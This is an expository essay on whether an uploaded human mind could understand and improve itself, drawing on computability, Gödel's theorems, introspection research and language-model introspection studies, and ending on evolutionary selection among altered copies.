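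### Foreseeing one's own next thought

Another argument starts from prediction. If our mathematician fully understood herself, it seems she should be able to predict what she will think next. But to do that, she might have to go through the thoughts she was trying to predict.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out where it leads is to follow it in nearly full detail. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, contrast such processes with the orbits of gas planets. A gas planet contains a vast number of molecules, but astronomers can ignore them and predict its path quite well from Kepler's laws. Wolfram strongly suspects that the human brain allows no such shortcut.

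The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proved a related result about "deciders", which are programs that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit. Suppose that somebody had a general method that could predict any decider's answer within that limit. Give every decider a number. Now build a contrary decider that does the following when it receives a number:

1. It uses the method to predict how the decider with that number would respond to its own number.
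2. It gives the opposite answer.

If the method is fast enough, the contrary decider also finishes in time, so it has a number like the others. Given its own number, it must give the opposite of the answer it gives. That is impossible, so any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves.

People can predict some of their own behaviour without simulating their neurons, as when someone who has drunk coffee every morning for twenty years expects to drink it tomorrow. Krumm and Müller conjecture that a general-purpose computer can reproduce most computations only by some form of step-by-step simulation, but they could not settle the question even for idealised machines. Nobody has shown that predicting human thought requires such simulation.

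Even without shortcuts, a faster computer can simulate a brain's decision before the brain reaches it. Lloyd imagines such a simulation showing a person the decision they are still struggling to make. An upload could do this with two copies of itself. If both started from the same saved state and received the same inputs, and one ran ten times as fast, the fast copy could report what the slow one was going to think. The fast copy still couldn't foresee its own thoughts, but the team, or the upload itself, could study them afterwards.

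A different problem arises when someone is determined to do the opposite of what is predicted. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Given the prediction that it will flash green, the box flashes red, and vice versa. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the problem in symbols. Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the action. A correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, but the box ensures that *A* = not-*P*. The predictor would therefore have to make *P* equal to not-*P*, which is impossible with any amount of knowledge or computing power.

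Our mathematician would be in the same position if each morning she announced which of two proofs she would work on, then deliberately worked on the other. Her team could still predict her choice correctly, as long as they didn't tell her the prediction. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks this shows only the obvious fact that people can't correctly predict something while acting to disprove their own prediction.

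The box is also a good reason not to treat self-prediction as a test of understanding. Almost anyone could build one and explain exactly how it works, yet still be unable to give it a correct prediction of what it was about to do. An upload that wanted a better memory would need to know whether a change would usually help it remember more. It could find this out by running a changed copy, without having to foresee its own thoughts.

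### What Gödel's theorems rule out

People often cite the logician Kurt Gödel in support of the view that minds can't understand themselves. In 1931 he published two theorems about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. The theorems apply to any system whose proofs a computer could check and which is strong enough for basic arithmetic. In their usual modern form, they are:

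- If the system is consistent, there is a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.
- If the system is consistent, it can't prove that it is consistent, meaning that its rules never lead to a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel connected the second theorem with self-knowledge. He said that if the human mathematical mind is equivalent to a finite machine, then the machine is "unable to understand completely its own functioning" (quoted in Fano and Graziani, 2011, *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge*). He meant that people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything this machine would prove is true, which is a much narrower claim than Pugh's. If they knew that, they would also know that the machine was consistent, which a consistent machine can't prove about itself. Gödel added that they could still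 have good empirical evidence, such as a long record of correct results.

Gödel concluded that either the mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems in arithmetic that it can never solve. He believed that the mind surpasses machines and that no such problems exist. A successful emulation of a mathematician would count against his belief, because it would be a program that could do everything she could. His limit on self-knowledge would then seem to apply to her.

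Even so, the argument fits real mathematicians only loosely. Fano and Graziani note that it depends on idealising them, for example by giving them unlimited time. A real group of mathematicians proves a finite number of theorems, and many different sets of rules could have produced the same ones. Mathematicians also make mistakes and retract them, whereas a formal system that proves a contradiction can prove anything.

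More importantly, incompleteness doesn't make a system hard to understand. The standard axioms for arithmetic fit on half a page, and students learn what each one does. Mathematicians can't prove these axioms consistent using the axioms alone, but they can using the stronger axioms of set theory. Our mathematician might similarly learn what every circuit in her brain contributes to her reasoning without being able to prove that her reasoning will never go wrong.

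The limit could still affect an extremely cautious upload. Suppose it reasoned like a consistent formal system and would accept a change only after proving that the changed mind would never derive a falsehood. It could never approve a successor that could prove everything it could and more, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. To accept such a successor, it would have to rely on tests and track records instead of proof, as people do when they trust a colleague.

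Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* did more than any other to link Gödel's theorems with minds in the public imagination. Hofstadter saw no Gödelian obstacle to understanding how minds work in general, which he compared to understanding how car engines work. Understanding every detail of a single brain would be harder, and harder still if the brain were one's own. Many readers have wrongly taken the book to claim an incompleteness theorem for minds, according to Nenu's *Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind* (2022). Hofstadter used Gödel's proof as an analogy for how a self could arise from neurons that follow fixed rules. Nenu doubts that even the analogy yields any insight that people couldn't get without it.

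The comparison with engines is helpful for uploads, but it leaves out the differences between individual brains. A mechanic who knows engines in general can fit a better part to almost any car. If brains store memories by a common mechanism, general knowledge might likewise be enough to improve our mathematician's memory. But her knack for finding proofs may depend much more on connections that only she has, formed over decades of work. Improving it could require the sort of detail that Hofstadter set aside, though not all of it, just as a mechanic doesn't need to know the position of each atom in a worn piston.

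### Ideas that may lie beyond human concepts

More radically, the philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that human minds may be unable to form the concepts needed to understand how brains produce consciousness. He calls this kind of limit cognitive closure. On AskPhilosophers (2013), a website where philosophers answered readers' questions, Richard Heck gave the example of cats, whose minds are not complex enough to understand calculus, let alone themselves. Heck thinks nobody can rule out in advance that humans are in a similar position, but also points out that there are many ways to measure complexity, and that the task isn't shown to be impossible just because a mind would be studying itself.

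David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, gives two reasons to expect some kind of closure. The first is that brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have left our ancestors with little more ability than hunting and gathering required. We would probably lack any ability that was neither useful on the savanna nor a side effect of one that was, even if a complete science depended on it. The second is statistical. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and none could grasp the whole of physical reality. By a rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace, if all *n* cases so far have had some feature, the chance that the next one has it too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For billions of species, this makes it almost certain that humans also lack the ability.

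Wolpert calls the statistical argument crude. No other species has built a radio telescope, so the same reasoning would make it almost certain that humans can't build one, though they have. Since humans are an exception in something so closely related, other species are a poor guide. The argument from energy has a similar gap, as Wolpert recognises. People can do advanced mathematics even though it was no help in avoiding lions, and nobody is sure why.

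Humans may well be unable to understand some truths, but the workings of the brain are not necessarily among them. McGinn's own example is consciousness, and an upload could improve its memory or reasoning without knowing why any brain is conscious. People also think with language, writing and other tools, and Wolpert describes a feedback loop in which these tools extend what people can think about and the new ideas lead to better tools. Nobody can picture a ten-dimensional space, but students can calculate distances in one by adding more terms to a formula.

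Tools have not eliminated the problem, and Wolpert argues that human language and mathematics are severely limited. A person can also follow every line of a calculation without understanding why it had to come out as it did. If an explanation of mathematical talent had too many parts to hold in human working memory, a person using notes might be able to check it but never come up with it.

Closure depends on the mind, so an upload might escape it by changing itself, an option that cats and humans lack. Suppose a blind search produced a copy of our mathematician that could hold eight items in mind instead of four. This copy might explain the original's talent. Hayek thought that a more complex brain might explain ours but still couldn't explain itself. If he was right, each improved copy could understand its predecessors but never fully understand itself, and it would understand the newest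 parts of its mind least. That might still be enough for the copies to keep improving, because a good explanation of the earlier version would suggest what to change next.

### Understanding divided among many minds

Even if nothing in principle prevents people from understanding a brain, its size would make the work very slow for one mind. An upload that spent one second on each of its 100 trillion synapses would need about 3.2 million years, without sleep. A million copies could divide the work, each examining 100 million synapses in a little over three subjective years. At 1,000 times human speed, they would finish in about 28 hours of real time.

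Each copy would then know only one-millionth of the synapses, and few of the brain's important functions are likely to fit inside one copy's share. Comparing every pair of shares would take about 500 billion comparisons.

Organisations handle this sort of problem with summaries. Suppose that each copy wrote one page, that 10,000 other copies each condensed a hundred of these pages into one, and that 100 more did the same with the results. A final copy could read the last hundred pages in an afternoon, with each page standing for a trillion synapses. Whether the final copy understood anything would depend on whether the brain can be summarised so drastically, which is again the question of whether it has anything like gas laws. Two details that looked trivial in separate reports might be vital in combination, and somebody would have to suspect this before they were left out of a summary.

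A group's knowledge can still be more than a collection of its members' separate findings. *Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) extends Hayek's ideas about individual brains to science and concludes that scientific knowledge is not a simple sum of individual scientists' contributions. Part of it lies in how they criticise and build on each other's work. A million copies could also store their findings in a database and use software to look for connections that none of them had noticed.

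Self-improvement may not require anyone to understand the whole mind. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but manufacturers keep producing better ones. An engineer can redesign a pump without understanding the rest of the aircraft if she knows what the pump must deliver, how much power it may draw and how it fails. This kind of divided knowledge could be enough to support the modest conclusion that uploads would come to somewhat exceed the best humans. One group of copies might understand how the brain stores new memories well enough to improve it, and tests on the whole mind could show whether anything else got worse.

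Hayek would have objected that a mind isn't made of separable parts. He argued that each mental process gets its character only from its relations to all the others, so nobody can fully explain one without explaining them all. The objection has some force, because brain regions have no specification like the one for an airliner's pump. But it concerns full explanation, and anaesthetists don't need a full explanation of the mind to put a patient to sleep.

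The strong conclusion, that improvement would continue without limit, is harder to support if knowledge of the brain is divided among different people. If the human brain is at a local maximum, further progress may depend on changing several parts at once, and people who each understand one part may not see which changes belong together. Someone with an overview would have a large advantage, but the overview could be quite coarse, like an aircraft designer's. Software could also provide part of it by working out which combinations were worth testing, without any mind understanding why they succeeded.

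In that case the upload would no longer be improving itself by understanding itself, at least not in the sense most optimists have in mind. The mathematician would wake up with a better memory because a million copies and a search program had selected the change, but she would understand little about why it worked.

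## What introspection reveals and what direct inspection would add

An upload could also study its mind as people do now, by introspection, which means learning about one's own mind from the inside, without instruments. Our mathematician can tell that she is hungry, that a tune is going through her head or that she is losing patience with a proof. If introspection also showed her how she finds proofs, she would have much of the understanding she needs to improve herself.

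For the most part, though, people observe the results of their thinking, not the process that produces them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. People asked for their mother's maiden name recall it at once, but when asked how they came up with it, most can say only that it just came to them. The mathematicians Jacques Hadamard and Henri Poincaré described some of their discoveries in much the same way. Hadamard wrote that a noise once woke him and he suddenly had the solution to an old problem. One of Poincaré's best ideas came to him as he stepped onto a bus, during a trip that had made him forget his work.

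Yudkowsky lists other things that people can't introspect on. We can observe our thoughts, but not our individual neurons, how the brain directs attention, why one thought follows another, how practice strengthens a skill or how a memory forms. Wilson and Dunn's *Self-Knowledge* adds perception and much of personality. Memory, attention and skill are among the things an upload would most want to improve.

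### Giving reasons without knowing the causes

People who can't say how they remembered a name still readily explain why they chose a job or liked a film. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these explanations come from people observing their own mental processes.

In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together in several different ways. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past. Most of them then solved the problem within 45 seconds, but even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. One psychology professor credited a mental image of monkeys swinging through trees. Some people had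 also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one. All of them said this hint had helped them and denied that the moving cord had.

Nisbett and Wilson also ran their own experiments. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said their mothers used Tide, or they liked the box. In another study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

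Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by considering what would plausibly cause it. Their explanations are often right, because the plausible cause is often the real one, but a stranger could have given the same explanations. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but denied that the others had influenced them. People who were only told about the experiments also expected the presence of others to make no difference.

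The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admit they were no better than their participants at predicting what would matter. They also compared groups, which can't show that a particular person was mistaken. About half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it without the word pairs, so some of those who credited their mothers for their answer were probably right.

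Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, describes a polarised debate between Nisbett and Wilson on one side and K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon on the other. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report quite accurately what they are thinking while they work on a task, even if they can't explain what causes those thoughts. For example, Ericsson's volunteer S.F. said that he remembered digits by coding them as running times. The experimenters tested this by giving him digits that made no sensible times, and his memory for them got much worse, which confirmed his account.

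### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the one the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

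Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised this to no more than 26%. In most of the other cases, people explained the choice they hadn't made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as they explained their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Others seemed to give their reason for the original choice, such as one who praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

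Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and don't mention it. They ran the experiment on a computer, first with colour photographs and then with faces, and swapped eight choices per person. Afterwards they told people about the swaps and asked which pictures had been wrong. Two other studies, *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, also measured both immediate and later detection:

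| Experiment | Swaps noticed at once | Swaps noticed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 13% | at most 26% |
| *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents | 10–11% | 55–58% |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* | 19% | 61% |
| Grassi and colleagues, photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces | 60% | 72% |

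Ten people never mentioned a swap during the photograph experiment. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choices they knew they hadn't made. People's pupils also widened more at wrong pictures than at right ones, even when they said nothing.

This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, but it may not explain the whole effect, because some people probably do miss the swap. People later identified 83% of the swaps they had failed to mention with photographs, but only 29% with faces, which the first experiment used. Participants also had five seconds to look at each picture before they explained their choice, with no card trick to convince them that they must have chosen it.

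### What people do know about their choices

While Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people wouldn't suspect, Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked about influences that people could see (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had scores on nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices.

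The average correlation between the weights people reported and those estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes. To test whether people were just inferring the weights from their own behaviour, the researchers showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accurate guesses. These observers did clearly worse, even though nobody had paid the original participants for accuracy. So people probably know something about their own choices that an observer doesn't.

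They knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% of them correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, such as considering only the most important attribute, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The task was easier than most self-study because it listed every possible influence. In the studies of homes, about half the participants had used a single attribute and only had to name it, although the others were still quite accurate.

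These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. People can often report what they deliberately considered, but they are much worse at detecting influences they never thought about. Our mathematician would probably know that she values short proofs but might not realize that she judges them more harshly before lunch.

### Do people observe their thoughts or interpret them?

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that we know our own judgements and decisions only by interpreting ourselves. On this theory, we use the same mental system to work out our own thoughts as we use for other people's. That system has direct access to our sensations, mental images and inner speech, but not to our beliefs or decisions. If our mathematician hears herself think "this is hopeless" and feels her attention drifting, she concludes that she has decided to give up,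 much as she would conclude that a colleague had given up if he sighed and put down his pen. She has more evidence about herself than about the colleague, and she interprets it so quickly that she seems to know her decision directly. This would explain why people can sincerely report decisions they never made.

In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argue that people can detect their own beliefs directly, without interpretation. They propose a simple mechanism that takes a belief, such as "the lemma is false", and produces a second one, "I believe that the lemma is false". They reply to Nisbett and Wilson that detecting a mental state is different from working out what caused it, since the shoppers knew which stockings they preferred and were wrong only about why.

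Choice blindness seemed to favour Carruthers, because people appeared to be wrong even about what they had chosen. Grassi and colleagues' results weaken that evidence. Morris and colleagues' results fit a direct route somewhat better, but they don't rule out interpretation, because deciders could remember inner speech that observers never heard. For an upload, the theories differ mainly in how far it should trust its reports of its own judgements. Under both theories, introspection could not reveal which mechanisms produced those judgements.

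The philosopher Thomas Metzinger offers an explanation of why people don't notice that these mechanisms are hidden. In *Being No One* (2003), he calls a mental representation transparent if introspection can't reach the processing that produced it. People are then aware only of what it represents. Someone looking at an apple sees an apple, not the brain's model of one. Metzinger thinks the brain also models the person it belongs to, and that people take this model for a self because they can't experience it as a model.

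Metzinger's sense of "transparent" is nearly the opposite of the engineering sense, which combines access and legibility. An upload could be transparent in both senses: it could inspect every one of its neurons and still experience being someone as seamlessly as we do. Even after reading about its self-model, it might not experience it as a model. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads on two equal lines make them look unequal, and they still look unequal after you measure them.

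### An upload that suspects a bias

Uploading by itself would not improve introspection. A faithful upload of one of the stocking shoppers would still favour the pair on the right, praise its quality and deny that position had affected its choice. Its only advantage would be that it could check its answer against a record.

Suppose our mathematician's upload keeps a list of four approaches to a problem and chooses one each morning. She notices that she usually chooses the last on the list. It always seems the most promising, but she suspects that its position is influencing her.

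The next morning, the computer saves her complete state just before she looks at the list, and records her brain's activity as she chooses. She picks the fourth approach, writes down her reason before seeing any data, and then compares the reason with the recording. Suppose software has already learned which activity accompanies her preference for an option. If this activity appeared 20 seconds before she first considered the merits of the fourth approach, her stated reason may have come after the decision. The timing wouldn't prove this, because she might have judged the merits without putting them into words.

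A better test is to restore the saved state and run a copy that sees the same list in a different order. Everything else can stay the same, including the simulated randomness in its neurons. If the copy chooses whichever approach is now last and finds it the most promising, the order determined the choice.

One rerun could still mislead her, because if two approaches were almost equally attractive, any small change might alter her choice. So she tries all 24 possible orders, 50 times each, with different simulated randomness every time. If each of the 1,200 runs takes five subjective minutes, one computer running at 1,000 times human speed can finish them in six minutes. Each approach appears equally often in each position, so if order makes no difference, she should choose the last option about 25% of the time. Suppose she chooses it 40% of the time, but also chooses one particular approach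 more than half the time wherever it appears. She would then know that she has a bias toward the last option, but also that her stated reason was partly right.

Nobody can do this with a biological person, because a person can't be returned to their state before they made a choice. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers in general, but not whether it influenced a particular shopper. The mathematician could find out whether position influenced a single choice.

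The method can miss a cause when another cause would have produced the same choice. If a colleague had also recommended the fourth approach, either the recommendation or the position might have been enough to make her choose it. Removing just one would then change nothing, so separate tests would suggest that neither mattered. She would have to vary both together, and with many suspected factors there would again be too many combinations to try. Somebody also has to suspect the right factor. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes. A recording could help here, because software can search it for activity that predicts her choices even if nobody knows in advance what to look for.

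She would still have to decide whether the influence was a fault. If she adds new ideas to the bottom of the list, the last one draws on everything she has learned so far, so preferring it may be sensible. If it is a fault, she may not be able to stop feeling that the last approach is the best, just as the two lines keep looking unequal. But she could have the computer shuffle the list every morning. This would remove the last approach's systematic advantage, and no one would need to know which neurons cause the bias or change any of them.

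### Labels for experiences

Introspection would still help interpret the recordings. Software might find a pattern of activity that appears several times a day, but somebody has to say whether it is boredom, doubt or a song stuck in the mathematician's head. She could press a key whenever she felt bored, and the software could look for what those moments had in common. Later it might detect boredom she hadn't noticed. Outside observers could supply some labels from her behaviour, but a person can look much the same when bored as when thoughtful.

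The labels would be only as accurate as her introspection. If Carruthers is right, she should trust her labels for sensations and inner speech more than her labels for decisions, which are already interpretations. She could check some of them with further tests. If a pattern she calls boredom disappears when the problem gets more interesting, the label is probably right, but if it disappears when the simulated room gets warmer, she may have been cold rather than bored.

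The pupil measurements show why reports and physical signals are both useful. Grassi and colleagues could use people's pupil size to tell whether a picture had been swapped, and were correct on 65.5% of trials, which is better than chance. But the same measurements couldn't predict whether a person would mention the swap. A signal from the body or brain may show that something has surprised a person without showing what they think about it.

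Watching a mind can also change it. Johansson and colleagues found that people who noticed one swap began watching for others, so the researchers also calculated the results without any trials after the first detection. An upload with a live display of its own boredom would have a similar problem. Seeing the signal rise might alarm the mathematician out of her boredom, or make it worse by reminding her how dull the work was.

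She could avoid this by recording first and looking later. To test her list, she could also use a saved state from before she became suspicious. Copies started from that state would know nothing about the test, however many times she ran it. But she would know the result, and might start avoiding the last approach even when it was the best. A new recording would then capture a slightly different mind from the one she had set out to study.

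### Can language models report on themselves?

Researchers can already run experiments of this kind on language models by changing a model's internal state and then asking it what it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity that goes with a word such as "dust" or "poetry" and added it to a model's processing during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

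At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it answered that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had evidently influenced the model's words, but the model didn't report the influence, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students didn't report the influence of the word pairs.

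Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran a test much like the mathematician's. They gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They trained one copy of Qwen to predict the results, and trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same task. They did the same for a second kind of experiment, which replaced part of Qwen's internal activity:

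| Predicting Qwen's answers | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| After removing a hint | 8.9% | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| After changing internal activity | 5.0% | 64.0% | 54.1% |

Before training, Qwen rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, although removing it often did. Training helped a great deal, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen. Li and colleagues think Qwen benefits from privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outsider doesn't have.

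Evidence from other studies is mixed on how general this advantage is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour better than explanations by other models, including stronger ones. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained versions of Qwen and Llama to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's, and each model predicted the other's answers as well as the other predicted its own. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an internal "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and could be read with instruments. Researchers could train the model to name the state without error, but without that training the model almost never reported it.

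None of this settles how human introspection works. Language models learn from human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can imitate introspection without doing any. A network that can detect an injected pattern may also work differently from a brain that notices its own decision. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) adds that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual, since they can't reliably tell a change to their internal state from a change to their input.

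The training results suggest that an uploaded mathematician could practice by guessing whether a factor had influenced her, checking the reruns, and repeating this for thousands of choices. Nobody knows whether a human mind would improve as much as Qwen did, and she might only be learning facts about herself that a colleague could learn from the same reruns. Those facts would still be useful when she had no time to run 1,200 copies of herself.

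## Changing an emulated brain and testing the result

When our mathematician's upload finds that she favours the last item on a list, she can compensate by shuffling the list, without changing her brain. But most gains in ability would require changes to the brain. Some of these, such as simulating a drug's effects, take little knowledge of how she thinks, while others, such as redesigning her memory, take a great deal.

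### Drugs without a body

Methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders sold under names such as Ritalin, slows the removal of two signalling chemicals, dopamine and noradrenaline, from the gaps between neurons. If an emulation models these chemicals, a programmer could imitate the drug by lowering the rate of removal. The upload would not risk a racing heart or liver damage, because it would have neither organ. The programmer could also limit the effect to one region, keep the dose constant, or imitate substances that the walls of blood vessels keep out of a living brain. If the emulation only summarises the chemistry, imitating the drug is harder, because someone must first measure its effect on each type of neuron.

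Drugs produce only small cognitive gains in living people. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in which healthy adults took a single dose of a drug before a mental test. Methylphenidate raised scores by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and modafinil, which is used to treat sleepiness, raised them by 0.12. Dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. On an intelligence test, 0.21 standard deviations would be about three points.

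Performance on difficult problems may improve even less. In a 2023 study, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues asked people to choose the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit, a puzzle with no simple method for solving it. On each of the same three drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations than on a placebo, but they chose less carefully and ended up with less valuable sets. Those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, which is a bad sign for someone already near the top of the human range.

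Even without a body, a faithful emulation would also reproduce many of a drug's side effects, because anxiety, sleeplessness and dependence arise largely in the brain. It would also reproduce much of the tolerance that makes a steady dose weaker over time, which develops as neurons become less sensitive to the drug. A programmer could stop the neurons from adjusting, but those adjustments may help keep the brain stable.

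Hormones pose a similar problem. An overactive thyroid makes some people feel quick and tireless for a while, and an upload could have the hormone's effect on its brain without the strain on a heart. But the effects on the brain can also include agitation and poor concentration, and a person who feels quick may not be thinking well. Simulated drugs seem most likely to bring the mathematician's bad days closer to her good ones.

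### Stimulation and extra neurons

Researchers can also influence a brain with electricity. The easiest method is to pass weak currents through the scalp, but in 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues found that a single session had no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking, although others have criticised how they pooled the studies. Electrodes inside the brain are more precise. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues studied 25 epilepsy patients who already had such electrodes for medical reasons. While the patients learned lists of words, software used their brain activity to predict when they would fail to store a word, and stimulated part of the temporal lobe at those moments. Recall improved by about 15%.

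This method would suit an emulation well, because a programmer could add current to any set of neurons, at any instant, without surgery. The software also only needs to predict lapses, not explain them. But the stimulation helped the patients by rescuing them from lapses. In an earlier experiment, the same group found that stimulation helped when the brain was in a poor state for learning and did harm when it was in a good one. An upload that used the method might therefore have fewer lapses but perform no better at its best.

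Adding neurons might raise the peak. New neurons in an adult upload would start without learned connections, and studies of mice offer some evidence about what happens as such neurons form connections. Adult mice continue to produce neurons in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. In 2011 Amar Sahay and colleagues genetically altered mice so that more of these neurons survived. The mice became better at telling similar places apart, but performed about the same as other mice on several other tests of learning. In 2014 Katherine Akers and colleagues found that when mice grew more new neurons after learning something, they were more likely to forget it, presumably because the new neurons disturbed existing connections.

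For an upload, this suggests letting a natural process run further instead of wiring in neurons by hand. The mathematician might distinguish similar ideas more sharply but lose some of what she already knows. She could keep the old copy and compare the two. Nobody knows whether extra neurons of this kind would let her hold more in mind at once, an ability that also depends on other brain regions.

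### Hanson's comparison with old software

Robin Hanson expects uploads to gain from tweaks like these but not from any deeper reorganisation. In discussing wages, he considers a time when 1,000 useful tweaks are available. If each independently raised an upload's output by 0.1%, together they would multiply it by 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. But their effects would probably not be independent. Two tweaks that both strengthen the effect of dopamine may help no more than one alone, or may do harm together.

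Hanson expects a limit by analogy with software. In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares uploading to running an old program on a new computer through an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one. The program then runs faster, but the company that owns it still can't improve it.

In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson makes the comparison more exact. He thinks extracting a general design for a mind from scanned brains would be hard in the same way as extracting one clean, general financial system from dozens of financial programs written decades ago. The programs all do similar jobs, but they are "spaghetti code", in which everything is tangled up with everything else. You also have only their object code, the instructions the machine carries out, and not the source code.

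Rafal Smigrodzki, the other participant in the exchange, replied that brains differ from old software in helpful ways. He argued that they are minor variations on a single theme, and that the sciences describing them make up for the missing programmers' comments. He added that brains organise themselves from comparatively few principles, so most of their bulk is learned detail. His best example was the brain–machine interface. With a few hundred electrodes and some signal processing, a patient can move a limb without using the cerebellum or the spinal cord, so the brain must have parts that engineers can bypass.

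Hanson answered that software that learns from statistics would be just as hard to disentangle, that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than typical programs, and that one example proves little. Hanson seems right about the interface. The electrodes pick up commands on their way out of the brain, and patients learn through practice to produce signals that the software can read. Whatever the mathematician uses to think of a proof may not send signals out of the brain like this, and may have no agreed measure of success like the movement of an arm. Smigrodzki may well be right about the number of principles, but knowing how a brain organises itself would help more with growing a new brain than with rearranging a grown one.

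Another reply to Hanson is that brains may be robust enough to benefit from experiments, because they can work well even after severe damage. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebrum to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children grow up able to walk, talk and study. In 2022 Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested 40 people who had undergone this surgery in childhood. On average they recognised more than 80% of faces and words correctly, although they did worse than people with both hemispheres.

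The inference is weak. A twin-engine aircraft can fly on one engine, but this doesn't show that a third would make it fly better. Patients who lose a hemisphere recover lost abilities or keep some of them, but they don't exceed the level they would have reached with two. They also have the operation as children, when the remaining half has years of growth in which to take over, whereas a mathematician's upload would normally be an adult.

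Robustness helps in a more modest way, because a search through random changes can work only if many of them leave the brain running. But if other parts of the brain compensate for a change, it makes no difference, and the search has nothing to select. Brains are also robust to what animals have had to survive, such as injuries and ageing, whereas a programmer could make changes that no animal has ever faced. For example, a single command could weaken all inhibitory synapses by 5% at once, which might cause seizures throughout the brain.

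Koene suggests in *Embracing competitive developments* that human intelligence may be so finely balanced that most modifications would endanger survival. Koene still favours emulation, because complete access to the emulated brain would let people try changes gradually and tentatively. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, but argues that people can try variations just as evolution can.

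### Selection among altered copies

Computer scientists call this approach an evolutionary algorithm. Applied to the mathematician, it would go like this:

1. Save her complete state.
2. Make many copies and change each one at random, for example by strengthening one type of synapse slightly in one region.
3. Give all the copies the same training and the same tests.
4. Keep the copies that do best and stop the rest.
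5. Copy the survivors, change them again and repeat.

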